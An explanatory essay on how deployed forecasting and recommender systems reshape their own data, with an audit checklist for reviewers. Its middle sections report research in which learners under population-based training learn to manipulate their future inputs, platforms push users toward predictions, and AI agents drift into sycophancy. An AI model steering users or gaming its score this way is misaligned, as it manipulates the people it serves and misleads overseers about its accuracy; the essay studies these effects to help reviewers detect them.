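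Most shops also hold safety stock, an extra amount to cover unusually busy days. This slows the decline but may not prevent it, because censoring reduces the variation in recorded sales as well as their volume. With 100 loaves in stock, the standard deviation is 9.4 for recorded sales and 16.3 for demand, so a shop that bases its safety stock on sales will hold too little.

Pedregal and Trapero (2024), in *Censored Data Forecasting*, simulated a year of daily orders. Under a standard smoothing method, stock levels deteriorated after the first stockout. Two methods that treated sales on sold-out days as a minimum for demand had less bias at every service target tested (the share of days on which the stock should be enough), from 80 to 99 per cent. The standard method did worst at the lower targets, where stockouts are more common, so a reviewer should start with products that the company allows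 to run out.

Pedregal and Trapero call the full spiral unrealistic because any stock manager would correct the forecasts by hand. That objection is fair for a shop with an attentive manager, but it is weaker where software places thousands of orders that nobody reads.

Hourly records can reveal the problem, which daily totals would hide, even if nobody logs lost sales. If a product usually sells until closing time but now stops selling at three in the afternoon, it has probably run out.

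### Beliefs that survive their own data

Economists call a situation like this a *self-confirming equilibrium*. People do what is best given their beliefs, and nothing they observe as a result contradicts those beliefs. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) traces the idea to Pierpaolo Battigalli in 1987 and, independently, to Drew Fudenberg and David Levine in 1993. In such an equilibrium, people may still be wrong about actions that nobody takes. If a firm rejects every applicant without a degree because its screening tool predicts that they would fail, it never finds out whether they would have. The airline's estimate likewise matches its sales at a protection level of 23.3 but is wrong about every higher level.

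Formenti proves, for a version of the theory in which people distrust their own models, that better feedback reduces the number of possible equilibria. If the airline records only sales, every level from 0 to 23.3 confirms itself, because all the protected seats sell. If it also counted the customers it turns away, then at a level of 10 it would sell 10 expensive tickets, see 4 more people ask for one, and raise the level. Only 23.3 would remain stable. Counting refusals would not take the airline above 23.3, because the customers it would need to notice bought cheap tickets and were never turned away.

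A belief can also survive when the data do contradict it. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define an equilibrium with two conditions: people do what is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs are the best fit among the ones their model allows. A *Berk-Nash equilibrium* does not require the fit to be good. The measure of misfit is

K(σ, θ) = Σₓ σ(x) × E[ln(Q(y | x) / Q_θ(y | x))],

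where σ(x) is how often the person takes action x, Q(y | x) is the true probability of outcome y after that action, and Q_θ(y | x) is the probability under a model with parameters θ. E is the average over the outcomes that actually occur. Because of the weights σ(x), errors about rare actions barely count.

In Esponda and Pouzo's example, a firm can charge either 2 or 10 for its product. It would sell 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price is better, with revenue of 68 against 20. The firm assumes that sales equal a − b × price, where a is between 33 and 40 and b is between 3 and 3.5. The true values are a = 42 and b = 4, both outside the ranges the firm assumes.

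If the firm always charged 2, its best-fitting model would be a = 40 and b = 3. Under this model, the firm would expect to sell 10 units at a price of 10, for revenue of 100, so it would switch to that price. If it always charged 10, its best-fitting model would lead it to switch back to 2. In the only equilibrium, it charges 2 on 35 occasions out of 36 and believes that a = 40 and b = 10/3, which makes the two prices look equally good. Its predictions at a price of 2 are nearly perfect, 33.3 units against actual sales of 34. At a price of 10 it expects to sell 6.7 units and repeatedly sells only 2, but it doesn't change its beliefs.

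Someone checking a deployed system should calculate the error separately for each kind of recommendation, because an overall average would make this firm's model look excellent.

### Systems that experiment can still lock in

Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour settles down, it settles at a Berk-Nash equilibrium, but it may not settle. In *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) worked out when it does for a system that uses *Thompson sampling* to choose between two wrong models. Each time it acts, the system picks one of the models at random, in proportion to how probable each seems, acts as if that model were correct, and then updates the probabilities.

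A hypothetical shop can charge $3 or $2 for a sandwich. An optimistic model predicts 60 sales at $3 and 80 at $2, so the higher price would bring in more revenue. A pessimistic model predicts 20 sales at $3 and 40 at $2, so the lower price would bring in more. Both models assume that cutting the price by a dollar adds 20 sales.

Suppose first that customers are less sensitive to price than this, and the shop would really sell 45 at $3 and 55 at $2. When it charges $3, sales are closer to the optimistic prediction, so it charges $3 more often. When it charges $2, sales are closer to the pessimistic prediction, so it charges $2 more often. The shop will eventually settle on one price, and luck in the early sales helps decide which. If it settles on $2, it earns $110 a day when it could earn $135. The built-in experiments don't correct this, because they become rarer as the system grows more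 confident.

Now suppose customers are more sensitive to price, and the shop would sell 35 at $3 and 65 at $2. Each price produces sales that favour the other model, so the shop switches between them forever. Recommendations that keep changing while the market stays the same can therefore be a sign of a false assumption, and they are easier to notice than a price that never moves.

Dai and colleagues show that this division depends on how the models are wrong rather than on the details of Thompson sampling. They expect a system with many candidate models to usually settle on one or a few.

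Other work extends the theory beyond repeated, unconnected decisions. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2015) covers cases where today's action changes tomorrow's conditions, such as a monopolist who does not realise that current prices affect later demand. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) applies Berk-Nash reasoning to AI agents and finds that a wrong model of the world narrows the conditions under which an agent avoids sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. There is less evidence about real organisations. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) observes that economic applications of misspecified learning have remained largely theoretical. The theory is a good guide to where a reviewer should look, but it does not estimate how often the trap occurs.

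### An audit of assumptions

A reviewer can look for such traps in three steps, and needs no access to the model's code for most of them.

1. List the model's assumptions. The documentation may give some of them, as the MIT slides do for airlines. To find the others, take each decision that the system controls and check whether its forecasts use that decision as an input. If a forecast of dear-ticket sales takes no account of the protection level, the model assumes that the level has no effect.
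2. For each assumption, write down an observation that would refute it. This should be specific enough for someone to look up, such as "flights with more protected seats sell more dear tickets".
3. Ask whether following the recommendations stops the organisation from making that observation.

The second step is hard even with plenty of data, because the data may lack the comparison needed. Esponda and Pouzo describe an instructor who criticises students after a poor performance and praises them after a good one. In their example performance is pure chance, so a poor result tends to be followed by a better one whatever the instructor does, but she concludes that criticism works. A company can make the same mistake with software that flags branches after a bad month. If head office intervenes in every flagged branch and most of them recover, the records will seem to show that intervention works.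 The company can only check this by comparing those branches with flagged branches that head office left alone.

| System | Assumption | What would refute it | What the recommendations do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline seats | Cheap tickets do not reduce dear sales | Higher dear sales when more seats are protected | The airline stops using high protection levels |
| Shop stock | Sales equal demand | Requests after the product runs out | Stock runs out more often, and nobody records the requests |
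| Bakery staffing | Demand is steady | Large irregular orders | The manager turns them down |
| Applicant screening | People without degrees would fail | Reviews of recruits without degrees | The firm hires none |
| Branch monitoring | Intervention causes recovery | Recovery in flagged branches left alone | Head office leaves none alone |

Old records sometimes contain the missing observation. While the airline was still spiralling down, it cut the protection level from 77 to 41.7, and its high-fare sales fell from 60.9 to 36.2. Its model implies that high-fare sales should be unrelated to the protection level. A real fall in demand could produce the same pattern, so the old records justify a test but do not prove the model wrong. New flights provide no such evidence once the protection level has stopped moving, so it is worth keeping the early logs of both recommendations and results.

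The assumptions to test first are those that would change the recommendation if they turned out to be false, and not every false assumption would. Esponda and Pouzo compare two workers who misunderstand a progressive income tax. One believes that the tax rate on an extra pound equals her average tax rate, so she works too much. The other wrongly believes that every extra pound is taxed at the same rate, but she estimates that rate correctly around her own income and works exactly the right amount.

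An audit also goes out of date. When airlines simplified their fares, their software still assumed that demand for one fare didn't depend on which others were on sale, and that assumption became much less accurate. *Revenue Management Under a General Discrete Choice Model of Consumer Behavior* (Talluri and van Ryzin, 2001) had already described a method that lets purchases depend on which fares are on sale, but an airline had no reason to adopt it until somebody noticed that customers were switching to cheaper fares. Any change in what an organisation sells, or to whom, is a reason to go through the list of assumptions again.

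## Checking whether the system gains from a more predictable world

The airline's software lowered its demand estimates because sales had fallen, so the drift was a by-product of routine updating, not something the software was rewarded for. Some systems score better when the people or processes they predict become more predictable, and training can then favour behaviour that makes them so. A reviewer needs to know which kind of drift a system has, because the fixes differ. Replacing the false assumption would stop the airline's spiral, but if a system's score improves when the world becomes simpler, preventing one way of simplifying it leaves the others available.

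### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) named the underlying effect *auto-induced distributional shift*, meaning a change in a system's input data caused by the system's own behaviour. Snow causes a distributional shift for a crash-prediction model trained on summer data, but the shift is not auto-induced because the model did not cause the snow. An auto-induced shift can be welcome, as when a school district's extra help works. A news service can cause two kinds of shift, one in who reads it and the other in what a given reader clicks on.

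Krueger and colleagues then separate three things that people tend to conflate when they talk about an "incentive". An incentive is *present* if a behaviour would improve the system's score. It is *revealed* to a learner (a model in training) if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. It is *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way.

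Suppose a news service judges its recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks, and some readers are easier to predict than others. There is then an incentive to drive away the readers who are hard to predict. This incentive stays hidden if training compares each prediction only with the click that followed, because readers who have left never enter that comparison. It is revealed if training also compares versions of the recommender by their accuracy some weeks later, when each has changed its own readership. Even then, the recommender may not act on it, perhaps because working out which articles drive readers away is too hard.

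Good behaviour so far is therefore weak evidence that no incentive exists. A developer can reveal a hidden incentive by changing how the system trains, even if the metric stays the same. Krueger and colleagues built two small tests in which this happens.

### Two tests that ordinary training passes

In the first test, a model predicts two random numbers at each step. Both average zero, so the intended answer is to predict zero for both. But whenever the model predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number loses all its randomness on the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, the intended answer gives an average squared error of 2 per step. Always predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to that number's error but removes the error on the first, for a total of about 1.25.

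Ordinary training passes this test because it adjusts the model after each step to reduce the error on that step. A prediction of 0.5 increases that error, and the later reduction in error does not affect the adjustment.

The second test uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. The learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
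|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more reward in the current round, but steady defection yields -1/2 per round, while steady cooperation yields 0. Krueger and colleagues make the learner *myopic*, so that it counts only the current reward and should defect. Cooperation counts as failure in this test because it means the learner is giving up reward now to change the conditions it meets next. A basic reinforcement learner also passes the test by defecting.

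Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it ranks them by their latest score, replaces the bottom 20 per cent with copies of the top 20 per cent, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. The error measure and the rewards did not change, yet learners in large populations now often failed both tests. A large population is more likely to contain a few learners that happen to give up some score now for a higher score later, and copying spreads them. Shorter intervals also made failure more common, because copying happened more often.

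Some learners failed even when the interval was a single step, so each outer-loop comparison covered only one round. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between a learner's successive actions. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, which puts it in the better row of the table. One that switches to defecting gains 1/2 once and then loses 1/2 on each later round, so copying tends to remove it.

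One failure occurred without an outer loop. Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of each action's value, mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, although it too counted only the current reward. The case is contrived, because Krueger and colleagues had to supply a particular starting state and one invented memory, and without them the learner always ended up defecting. Still, a horizon of zero in the settings file does not rule out this failure.

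Their remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates then improves conditions for the next learner to arrive, and gains no ranking advantage over it. In both tests, this reduced failures almost to the level of ordinary training. The main exception was small populations with very short intervals, where learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

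### The simulated news service

To test whether the same thing could happen in a more realistic product, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, a small neural network chooses the top article, and the reader clicks on an article. Readers of that type then become more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interested them, and their interest in its topic grows.

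Drift therefore happens in this simulation whatever the training method, and the experiment tested whether population-based training adds to it. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials of 20 learners, selecting on accuracy every ten steps, and matched each trial with one that used the same random seeds but no selection. Selection raised accuracy faster and made both the readership and the readers' interests change faster. The interests also changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the readership had typically collapsed to a single type.

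The extra shift appeared only above 60 per cent accuracy. Below that level, learners under population-based training caused less shift than the others did at the same accuracy. If real systems follow this pattern, a check on a weak early version could miss an effect that appears in a stronger one.

Context swapping did not work here. All 20 copies of the service start with the same readers, but the copies diverge as the learners influence those readers, so behaviour that suits one copy becomes wrong for another. Swapping made no clear difference to the shift under population-based training, and without population-based training it mainly interfered with learning. An organisation is likely to have the same problem, because two branches that have used different versions of a tool for a year are no longer interchangeable.

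Krueger and colleagues call the simulation an extremely crude representation of reality, and its results held only when the readership started out evenly mixed and changed faster than the readers' interests. The simulation shows that a change of training method can increase drift, but does not estimate how often that happens.

### When people do the selecting

Population-based training automates what software companies do by hand when they run several versions of a product and keep the one with the best figures. Suppose the vendor of the bakery's scheduling tool tries two versions for a year, each at a hundred bakeries. In an ordinary week both versions' forecasts are off by 5 per cent. Version A recommends a spare member of staff, so its bakeries keep accepting large orders. These come in one week out of ten, and in those weeks the forecast is off by 40 per cent. Version B recommends no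 spare staff, so its bakeries stop accepting large orders. The average error is 8.5 per cent for A and 5 per cent for B, so the vendor keeps B.

Neither version learned to discourage large orders, and the vendor may not know that B does, but the selection still favoured B because of it.

Better statistics would not have helped the vendor, because B's lower error is real. In *Incentive Alignment in Online Experimentation*, Soumalias, Mudd and Zaidi (2026) describe a problem at online platforms such as Meta, where they work. The people who develop a feature also decide what to test, and their rewards typically depend on measured effects, which tend to be too high. The paper recommends sample splitting and shrinkage, two ways to stop a lucky result from counting as a real one, but B's lower error would remain after both corrections.

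### Pushing behaviour toward the forecast

The vendor unintentionally rewards steering. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (Shmueli and Tafti, 2020) describes how a platform could steer users deliberately. The platform predicts what each user will do by some date, then uses notifications, offers or its choice of content to push users toward those predictions before that date.

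In their invented example, a ride-sharing platform wants to sell an insurer risk scores, which predict how much each driver will use the app while driving in a week's time. It first gives the insurer predictions for a sample of drivers. During the week, it sends extra notifications to drivers who are using the app less than predicted and fewer to those who are using it more. The predictions turn out to be very accurate, but the extra notifications have made some drivers more dangerous. The accuracy will also drop once the insurer buys scores for drivers whose app use the platform hasn't manipulated.

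Shmueli and Tafti show where the apparent improvement comes from. For users with a given profile, the expected squared error after the push is

noise + (average effect of the push + bias)² + variance of the model,

where the noise is the variation among such users after the push, the bias is their true average without a push minus the average prediction, and the last term is the error that comes from training on limited data.

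Suppose drivers with a certain profile use the app for 20 minutes a week while driving and the model predicts 26, a bias of −6. If the noise variance is 25 and the model's variance is 1, the expected squared error is 25 + 36 + 1 = 62. Notifications that add 6 minutes of use remove the bias and cut the error to 26, although the model has not improved. If they also make the drivers more alike, so that the noise variance drops to 9, the error falls to 10. Any increase of less than 12 minutes reduces the error, as long as the noise doesn't grow.

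The insurer could easily miss this, because a routine A/B test splits customers into two groups at random, which spreads the pushed drivers evenly over both.

Shmueli and Tafti say they offer no new evidence of platforms doing this. The method also requires someone to reward the system that influences behaviour for matching an earlier forecast, which is an odd objective, though less far-fetched inside an organisation. One of their other examples is predicted delivery times, which become more accurate if the platform gets drivers to speed up or slow down. A delivery firm that paid its dispatchers for accurate arrival times would create the same objective without machine learning, and drivers could improve the figures by waiting nearby until the promised time.

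### Measuring the power to steer

What a firm can gain by steering depends on how far it can move people. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's *performative power* as the largest average change that any action open to it would cause:

P = the maximum over actions f of (1/N) Σᵤ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here N is the number of people, z(u) is the current data on person u, and z_f(u) is the data on the same person if the firm took action f. The analyst decides whom to count and how to measure the distance, dist. For a video platform, dist might be the change in what creators produce, or in the hours that viewers spend on some genre. The maximum is hard to find, but the measured effect of any action gives a lower bound. In the earlier recruitment example, raising θ from 0.143 to 0.25 changes each recruit's chance of passing by about 3 percentage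 points, so the firm's power over pass rates is at least 0.03.

The same paper separates learning from steering with a small piece of algebra. Write R(φ, θ) for the average error of model θ on the data that model φ produces. If φ is the model now in use, the performative risk of a candidate θ is

PR(θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)].

The first term is the candidate's error on existing data, and learning can reduce only this term. The bracketed term is the further change in error after the candidate has altered the data.

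For the recruitment firm, let φ be the stable model, 0.143, and the candidate be the performative optimum, 0.25. On existing records the candidate has a higher error than the stable model, 0.241 against 0.230. Once managers act on its scores, the pass rates move and its error falls by 0.016, to 0.225. A comparison on old records would therefore have rejected the candidate, even though a long enough live trial would have chosen it. This is why Hardt and colleagues count A/B testing among the ways a firm can optimise over the effects of its own model. When a version does worse than its rival on old records but better in use, steering is one possible reason, and a reviewer should rule it out before crediting the model with the improvement.

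Hardt and colleagues also prove that a model fitted to existing data has a performative risk at most 4LP above the best achievable, where L, as before, measures how sharply the loss responds to the data. When P is near zero, the firm can therefore gain almost nothing from steering. A high P shows that the firm could steer, but not that it does.

In their model, a firm has more power when it can tailor its decisions to each person and less when people have alternatives. Two firms that offer perfect substitutes have none. This is a concern for anyone reviewing a workplace tool, because employees can rarely switch to a rival one. A vendor with a tiny market share may still have a lot of power over the staff who have to follow its schedules.

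Hardt and colleagues give an example of steering that is close to drift toward the model. A platform could reward creators for making consistent videos, so that each video's audience size became easier to predict.

### Do recommenders make people more predictable?

The best-known claim that this already happens comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he argued that an algorithm built to maximise clicks goes beyond finding what users like and changes their preferences to make them more predictable. In his view, this pushes users toward extremes, because people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable.

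*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) gives two conditions for the incentive: the content must influence users' opinions, and the changed opinions must affect what the algorithm maximises. Both are plausible for social media, so the incentive is probably present there. Russell makes the much stronger claim that deployed algorithms act on it.

Extreme content in people's feeds does not show whether a recommender gains from making them more predictable. Angry political posts attract clicks today, so an algorithm that counted only today's clicks would show them too, regardless of their effect on people's later opinions. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, suggests that any gain from making people more predictable may be lost in noise, and may be small compared with the gain from showing people what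 they already like. Recommenders can gain plenty without steering people. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates that Netflix would lose 12 per cent of its engagement if it recommended the same popular titles to everyone.

The largest recent field experiment also counts against the simplest version of the worry, that recommenders narrow what people choose. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, studied 8.5 million Netflix subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the starting version of the recommender, and the other received every update Netflix released. The updates increased the number of different titles a subscriber played by 1.2 per cent. Across all subscribers, a standard index of how concentrated viewing is on a few titles fell by 1.2 per cent.

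However, how varied someone's viewing is doesn't determine how predictable it is. If someone chooses at random each evening between two favourite series, nobody can expect to guess the choice more than half the time. Someone who watches the first title on the screen every night, always a new one, has far more varied habits but is perfectly predictable. In the Netflix experiment, the share of viewing sessions that began with a recommended title rose by 0.5 per cent. We would expect that rise if Russell's claim were true, but also if the recommendations had simply improved. The experiment, whose authors all worked for Netflix, compared a newer recommender with a slightly older one for two months, so it also can't show how years of recommendations affect people.

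A study of a Chinese short-video platform provides stronger evidence of a feedback loop. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed a week in 2022 when the platform encouraged users to go to bed. Between one and five in the morning, it gave a small ranking boost to videos of celebrities telling viewers to go to sleep. Users randomly chosen to be eligible for the boost increased their late-night use by 14.75 per cent, and their total use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

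Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to find out that they liked it. If so, the campaign supplied the missing data, and the recommender adjusted to tastes that already existed. Some users may instead have acquired the taste during the campaign, but this seems less likely because the boost stopped for each user after one reminder video. In either case, the platform's staff started the change. The experiment shows how much a brief nudge can alter what a recommender learns, but it is not an example of a recommender learning through training that changed users are profitable.

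Neither experiment set out to measure predictability, and the field has mostly studied other outcomes. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 articles and sorted what they measured into nine outcomes, which include diversity, polarisation and radicalisation but not predictability. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) reviews methods that do measure it. They start from the entropy of people's past choices, or roughly how irregular those choices are, and calculate the highest accuracy that any algorithm could reach in predicting them. Comparing that maximum between randomly assigned groups of users would test Russell's claim much more directly than counting titles.

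Simulations cannot fill the gap. Even their results on diversity depend on the setting. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), simulated users who followed more recommendations developed more varied habits. The increase was large with data from the music service Last.fm and small with data from Amazon. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) found that diversity across all users together could fall by up to 28 per cent.

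Simulations of manipulation depend even more on their designers' assumptions. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) describes earlier work by Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which a simple reinforcement learner came to polarise its simulated users. This was possible because those users were designed to become more polarised when they saw opposing views. Real people may not respond like that, or not strongly enough for training to pick up the effect. Sparr trained recommenders with rewards chosen to encourage manipulation, and says the thesis does not prove that anyone is doing this now.

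Russell identified a real incentive, but he stated as fact a claim that the field evidence has not established. The evidence hasn't refuted it either, because the experiments measured other things.

### A checklist for a deployed system

A reviewer cannot settle that argument, but can find out whether a particular system has the incentive. If the system can affect its own future inputs and easy cases raise its score, it has the incentive. A long reward horizon, or selection among versions on live results, can reveal the incentive. Finding out whether the system acts on it requires evidence about the system's actual effects.

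1. **Over what period does the reward count?** Ask for the exact quantity that training maximises. A forecast that training scores only against next week's sales earns nothing for making later weeks easier, whereas a system that maximises a customer's clicks over a month does. Proxies can lengthen the horizon without anyone noticing. Aridor and colleagues report that Netflix optimises for signals such as plays and thumbs-up ratings because they stand in for long-term retention.

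2. **Who selects among versions, and on what metric?** Count the people as well as the software: the vendor's engineers, or a manager who compares two products. If every version faces the same old records, steering earns no credit. It can earn credit in a live trial where each version keeps its own users long enough to change them. When the company instead picks a version at random for every request, all the versions share the same users, and one that makes them more predictable helps its rivals just as much. Such a trial can't detect genuine long-term benefits either, so companies have good reasons to run the other kind.

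3. **Can the system affect its own future inputs?** Take each input in turn and ask whether anyone acts differently because of the output, and whether that changes the input. The bakery's tool cannot affect the weather data it uses, but it can affect the sales records. Check also whether the output decides which cases reach the system at all, as it did at the bakery. For chat assistants the answer is nearly always yes. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a prompt and its response can affect how both the user and the model behave later on.

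4. **Do easy cases raise the score?** Break the score down by type of case, then recalculate it without the hardest type, leaving the model alone. For the bakeries that still take large orders, the average error would fall from 8.5 to 5 per cent. Average error, on-time arrivals and the share of cases that software handles without help can all improve when difficult work goes elsewhere. Total profit would not improve if the difficult work made money. A big difference in the recalculated score doesn't mean that the system has driven the hard cases away, but it does tell the reviewer which cases to count first.

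## Looking for changes people make to suit the model

An organisation can rearrange itself around a system even if the system is never retrained and isn't rewarded for making the world predictable. People notice what the system handles well and give it more of that. A recruiter learns which job descriptions bring back sensible candidates, and a programmer learns which libraries a coding assistant uses without mistakes. They make their work legible to the system themselves, often for good reasons, whereas Scott's officials imposed legibility from above.

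In software, hiring and management, researchers have measured how models respond to different inputs far more often than they have measured whether people changed their work as a result. A reviewer needs evidence of both, because a model that does better with some inputs gives people a reason to adapt, but they may not notice the difference or may not care.

### The languages that coding assistants know best

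In *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five language models the same 3,011 programming problems in each of nine languages, 135,495 requests in all. The problems came from LeetCode, a site of short programming puzzles with automatic marking. They submitted the models' programs without corrections and counted only first attempts. The languages ranged from Python, with about 185,000 projects that had more than 100 stars (a kind of public bookmark) on the code-hosting site GitHub, to Erlang, with 1,200, and Racket, with 450.

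The models succeeded significantly more often in the popular languages. In the niche ones, many of their programs would not even compile.

Every language got the same puzzles, so puzzle difficulty does not explain the gap between popular and niche languages. But Racket and Erlang differ from Python in more than popularity. They work on principles that most programmers rarely use. The models may also have partly memorised answers to LeetCode puzzles, which circulate widely in the popular languages. Gu and colleagues leave open how much AI adds to the advantages that popular languages already had. Their five models date from 2024 and 2025. Models have improved a great deal since, and the gap may have narrowed.

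Assistants also choose languages and libraries that nobody asked for. Gu and colleagues cite an experiment by Twist and colleagues (2025) in which models chose Python 58 per cent of the time for tasks where speed was critical and a faster language, such as Rust, might have been better. NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, appeared in up to 48 per cent of completions, even where an alternative may have been more suitable. This habit could continue after the difference in skill disappears. A future model might write excellent Racket and still start every project in Python unless told not to.

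How far a default like this spreads depends on what people choose when they ignore it. Suppose 60 per cent of new projects use library A, the rest use library B, and an assistant always suggests the more common one. If three developers in ten accept the suggestion and the others go on splitting 60 to 40, A's share rises to 72 per cent and stays there. But if the others choose each library in proportion to its current share, perhaps because they copy colleagues, A's share rises from 60 to 72, then 80, then 86 per cent, and approaches 100. An experiment on models cannot show which case is closer to the truth, because that depends on how developers choose.

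### Picking a library because the model can use it

Some researchers recommend that teams adapt to their model on purpose. In *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) propose that a team choosing between software libraries consider how well its language model uses each one. They tested six models on 170 Python libraries across 61 kinds of task, and scored the resulting code on whether it did the job and on its performance, maintainability, readability and reliability.

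Zhang and colleagues' best-known figure is that the scores of two similar libraries can differ by 84 per cent. It matches an example in which GPT-4o was asked to read a file of map data and convert it to another coordinate system. Code that used the library GDAL scored 90.28, while code that used Shapely scored 48.83 and would not run. When they repeated the prompt, the Shapely code still tended to score lower, but by at most about 20 per cent. The comparison is also not quite fair, because GDAL is designed to read and convert such files, whereas Shapely works on geometric shapes and relies on other libraries for file formats and coordinate systems. A human programmer would also have found the task harder with Shapely.

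Across the whole experiment, 11.17 per cent of pairs of competing libraries differed significantly, so for most pairs a team would have had no clear reason to let the model influence its choice.

Where there was a difference, the better library usually varied from model to model. A team that chose a library to suit this year's model could find that next year's model works better with the one the team rejected. Zhang and colleagues also found that better prompts improved the code and narrowed the gaps between libraries. Improving prompts takes much less work than rewriting an application to use a different library.

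Zhang and colleagues warn that differences in proficiency could drive developers toward a few winners and make the software ecosystem less diverse. Their own advice would contribute to this if many teams followed it. They argue for the effect on adoption but did not measure it, since their experiment scored code and did not study teams' choices.

### Did coding assistants make TypeScript popular?

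The best-known evidence that developers are adapting concerns TypeScript, a version of the web language JavaScript in which programmers can declare what type of value each variable holds. In August 2025 it overtook Python and JavaScript to become the most-used language on GitHub. InfoQ's *ai reshapes language choice* (2026) reports 2.636 million contributors a month, 66 per cent more than a year earlier, which is a gain of about 1.05 million. GitHub's *What the fastest-growing tools reveal about how software is being built* likewise reports an increase of over one million.

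GitHub attributes much of the rise to AI. In GitHub's *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)*, Andrea Griffiths, who promotes the company's products to developers, describes a "convenience loop". When a task goes smoothly, people remember which technology they used and use it again. InfoQ adds that the extra use produces more training data, which further improves the assistants.

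GitHub suggests that assistants might favour TypeScript because declared types let a developer quickly check whether generated code makes sense, and because so much TypeScript code is available for training. In GitHub's *TypeScript, Python, and the AI feedback loop changing software development*, Idan Gazit, who leads the company's research group, says that a model trained on a trillion examples of TypeScript and only thousands of Haskell will be better at TypeScript.

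Neither reason fits the growth of all three leading languages. It's FOSS's *GitHub’s 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends* reports that over the same year the number of contributors rose by 48.78 per cent for Python and 24.79 per cent for JavaScript. JavaScript roughly kept pace with GitHub itself, which gained 36 million developers, an increase of about 25 per cent, to reach more than 180 million. If the volume of training code were decisive, JavaScript should have done much better, because Gu and colleagues counted almost as many well-starred projects in JavaScript as in Python. Python does not require declared types, so it should have done worse if they were decisive. Python's growth also has another obvious source, since it is the main language for building AI systems.

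A simpler explanation is that the tools changed their defaults. Web developers usually start from a *framework*, a ready-made skeleton for an application, and popular ones such as Next.js and Astro now set up new projects in TypeScript. Someone who accepts the default is counted as a TypeScript contributor without having compared languages, and this would happen even without an AI assistant. InfoQ accepts this as part of the cause.

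A comparison within one framework could help separate the two explanations. If defaults caused the rise, TypeScript should have grown about as fast among developers who don't use assistants as among those who do. GitHub says developers who use AI tools are more likely to adopt typed languages for new projects, but gives no figures. Even a large difference might only mean that people who try new assistants also try new frameworks. Evidence that the same developers changed their habits soon after getting an assistant would be more convincing.

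GitHub also has a commercial interest in the answer, because it sells the coding assistant Copilot. Gazit's group created Copilot, and Griffiths's article recommends a dashboard for tracking its use. This interest gives little reason to doubt the contributor counts, which GitHub is well placed to make. The explanation calls for more caution, because GitHub benefits if customers believe that assistants now determine which technologies succeed.

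The articles may help make their own claim true. Griffiths warns that people who choose technologies without considering AI compatibility are inviting friction. A manager who acts on that warning strengthens the trend, whether or not assistants contributed to it before.

GitHub also reports that the use of shell scripts, which many programmers dislike writing, roughly tripled in AI-generated projects, rising by 206 per cent. Gazit attributes this to agents doing the unpleasant part, so that people now use the right tool. If so, assistants can widen choice as well as narrow it. But if the number of AI-generated projects also tripled, shell scripts would be no more common among them than before.

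### What the 2026 figures add

A *coding agent* is an AI system that programs with little supervision, and a *pull request* is a proposed change to a project that someone can review before accepting it. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, cites GitHub's annual review, *Octoverse* (2026), which reports that agents drafted more than 40 per cent of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17 per cent in March. GitHub treats the number of agents it detects as a minimum.

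Because of this growth, usage statistics such as counts of pull requests by language increasingly measure agents' habits as well as people's preferences, since an agent that starts a project may choose the language and libraries itself. The feedback loop also gets shorter. If developers train the next models on public code that agents wrote, a model's habits can reinforce themselves even if no programmer finds them convenient. This is an inference from how developers train models, and the GitHub figures do not test it.

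The figures Rojas cites from the 2026 report are about agents, not languages. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), from the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, covers languages and drew on more than 30,000 respondents. JavaScript came first, used by 62 per cent of respondents, followed by Python, SQL and HTML/CSS at 58 per cent each. The ten most-used languages were mostly the same as the year before, but a survey like this is slow to show a change in new projects, because someone who starts all new work in TypeScript and still maintains an old JavaScript site counts as a user of both.

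Outsiders have also lost a convenient way to check GitHub's claims. *GitHub Language Trends*, an independent tracker, notes that GitHub stopped including language information in its public activity records in October 2025. The tracker filters out accounts that look automated, which helps it show what people choose but makes it less useful for studying what agents do.

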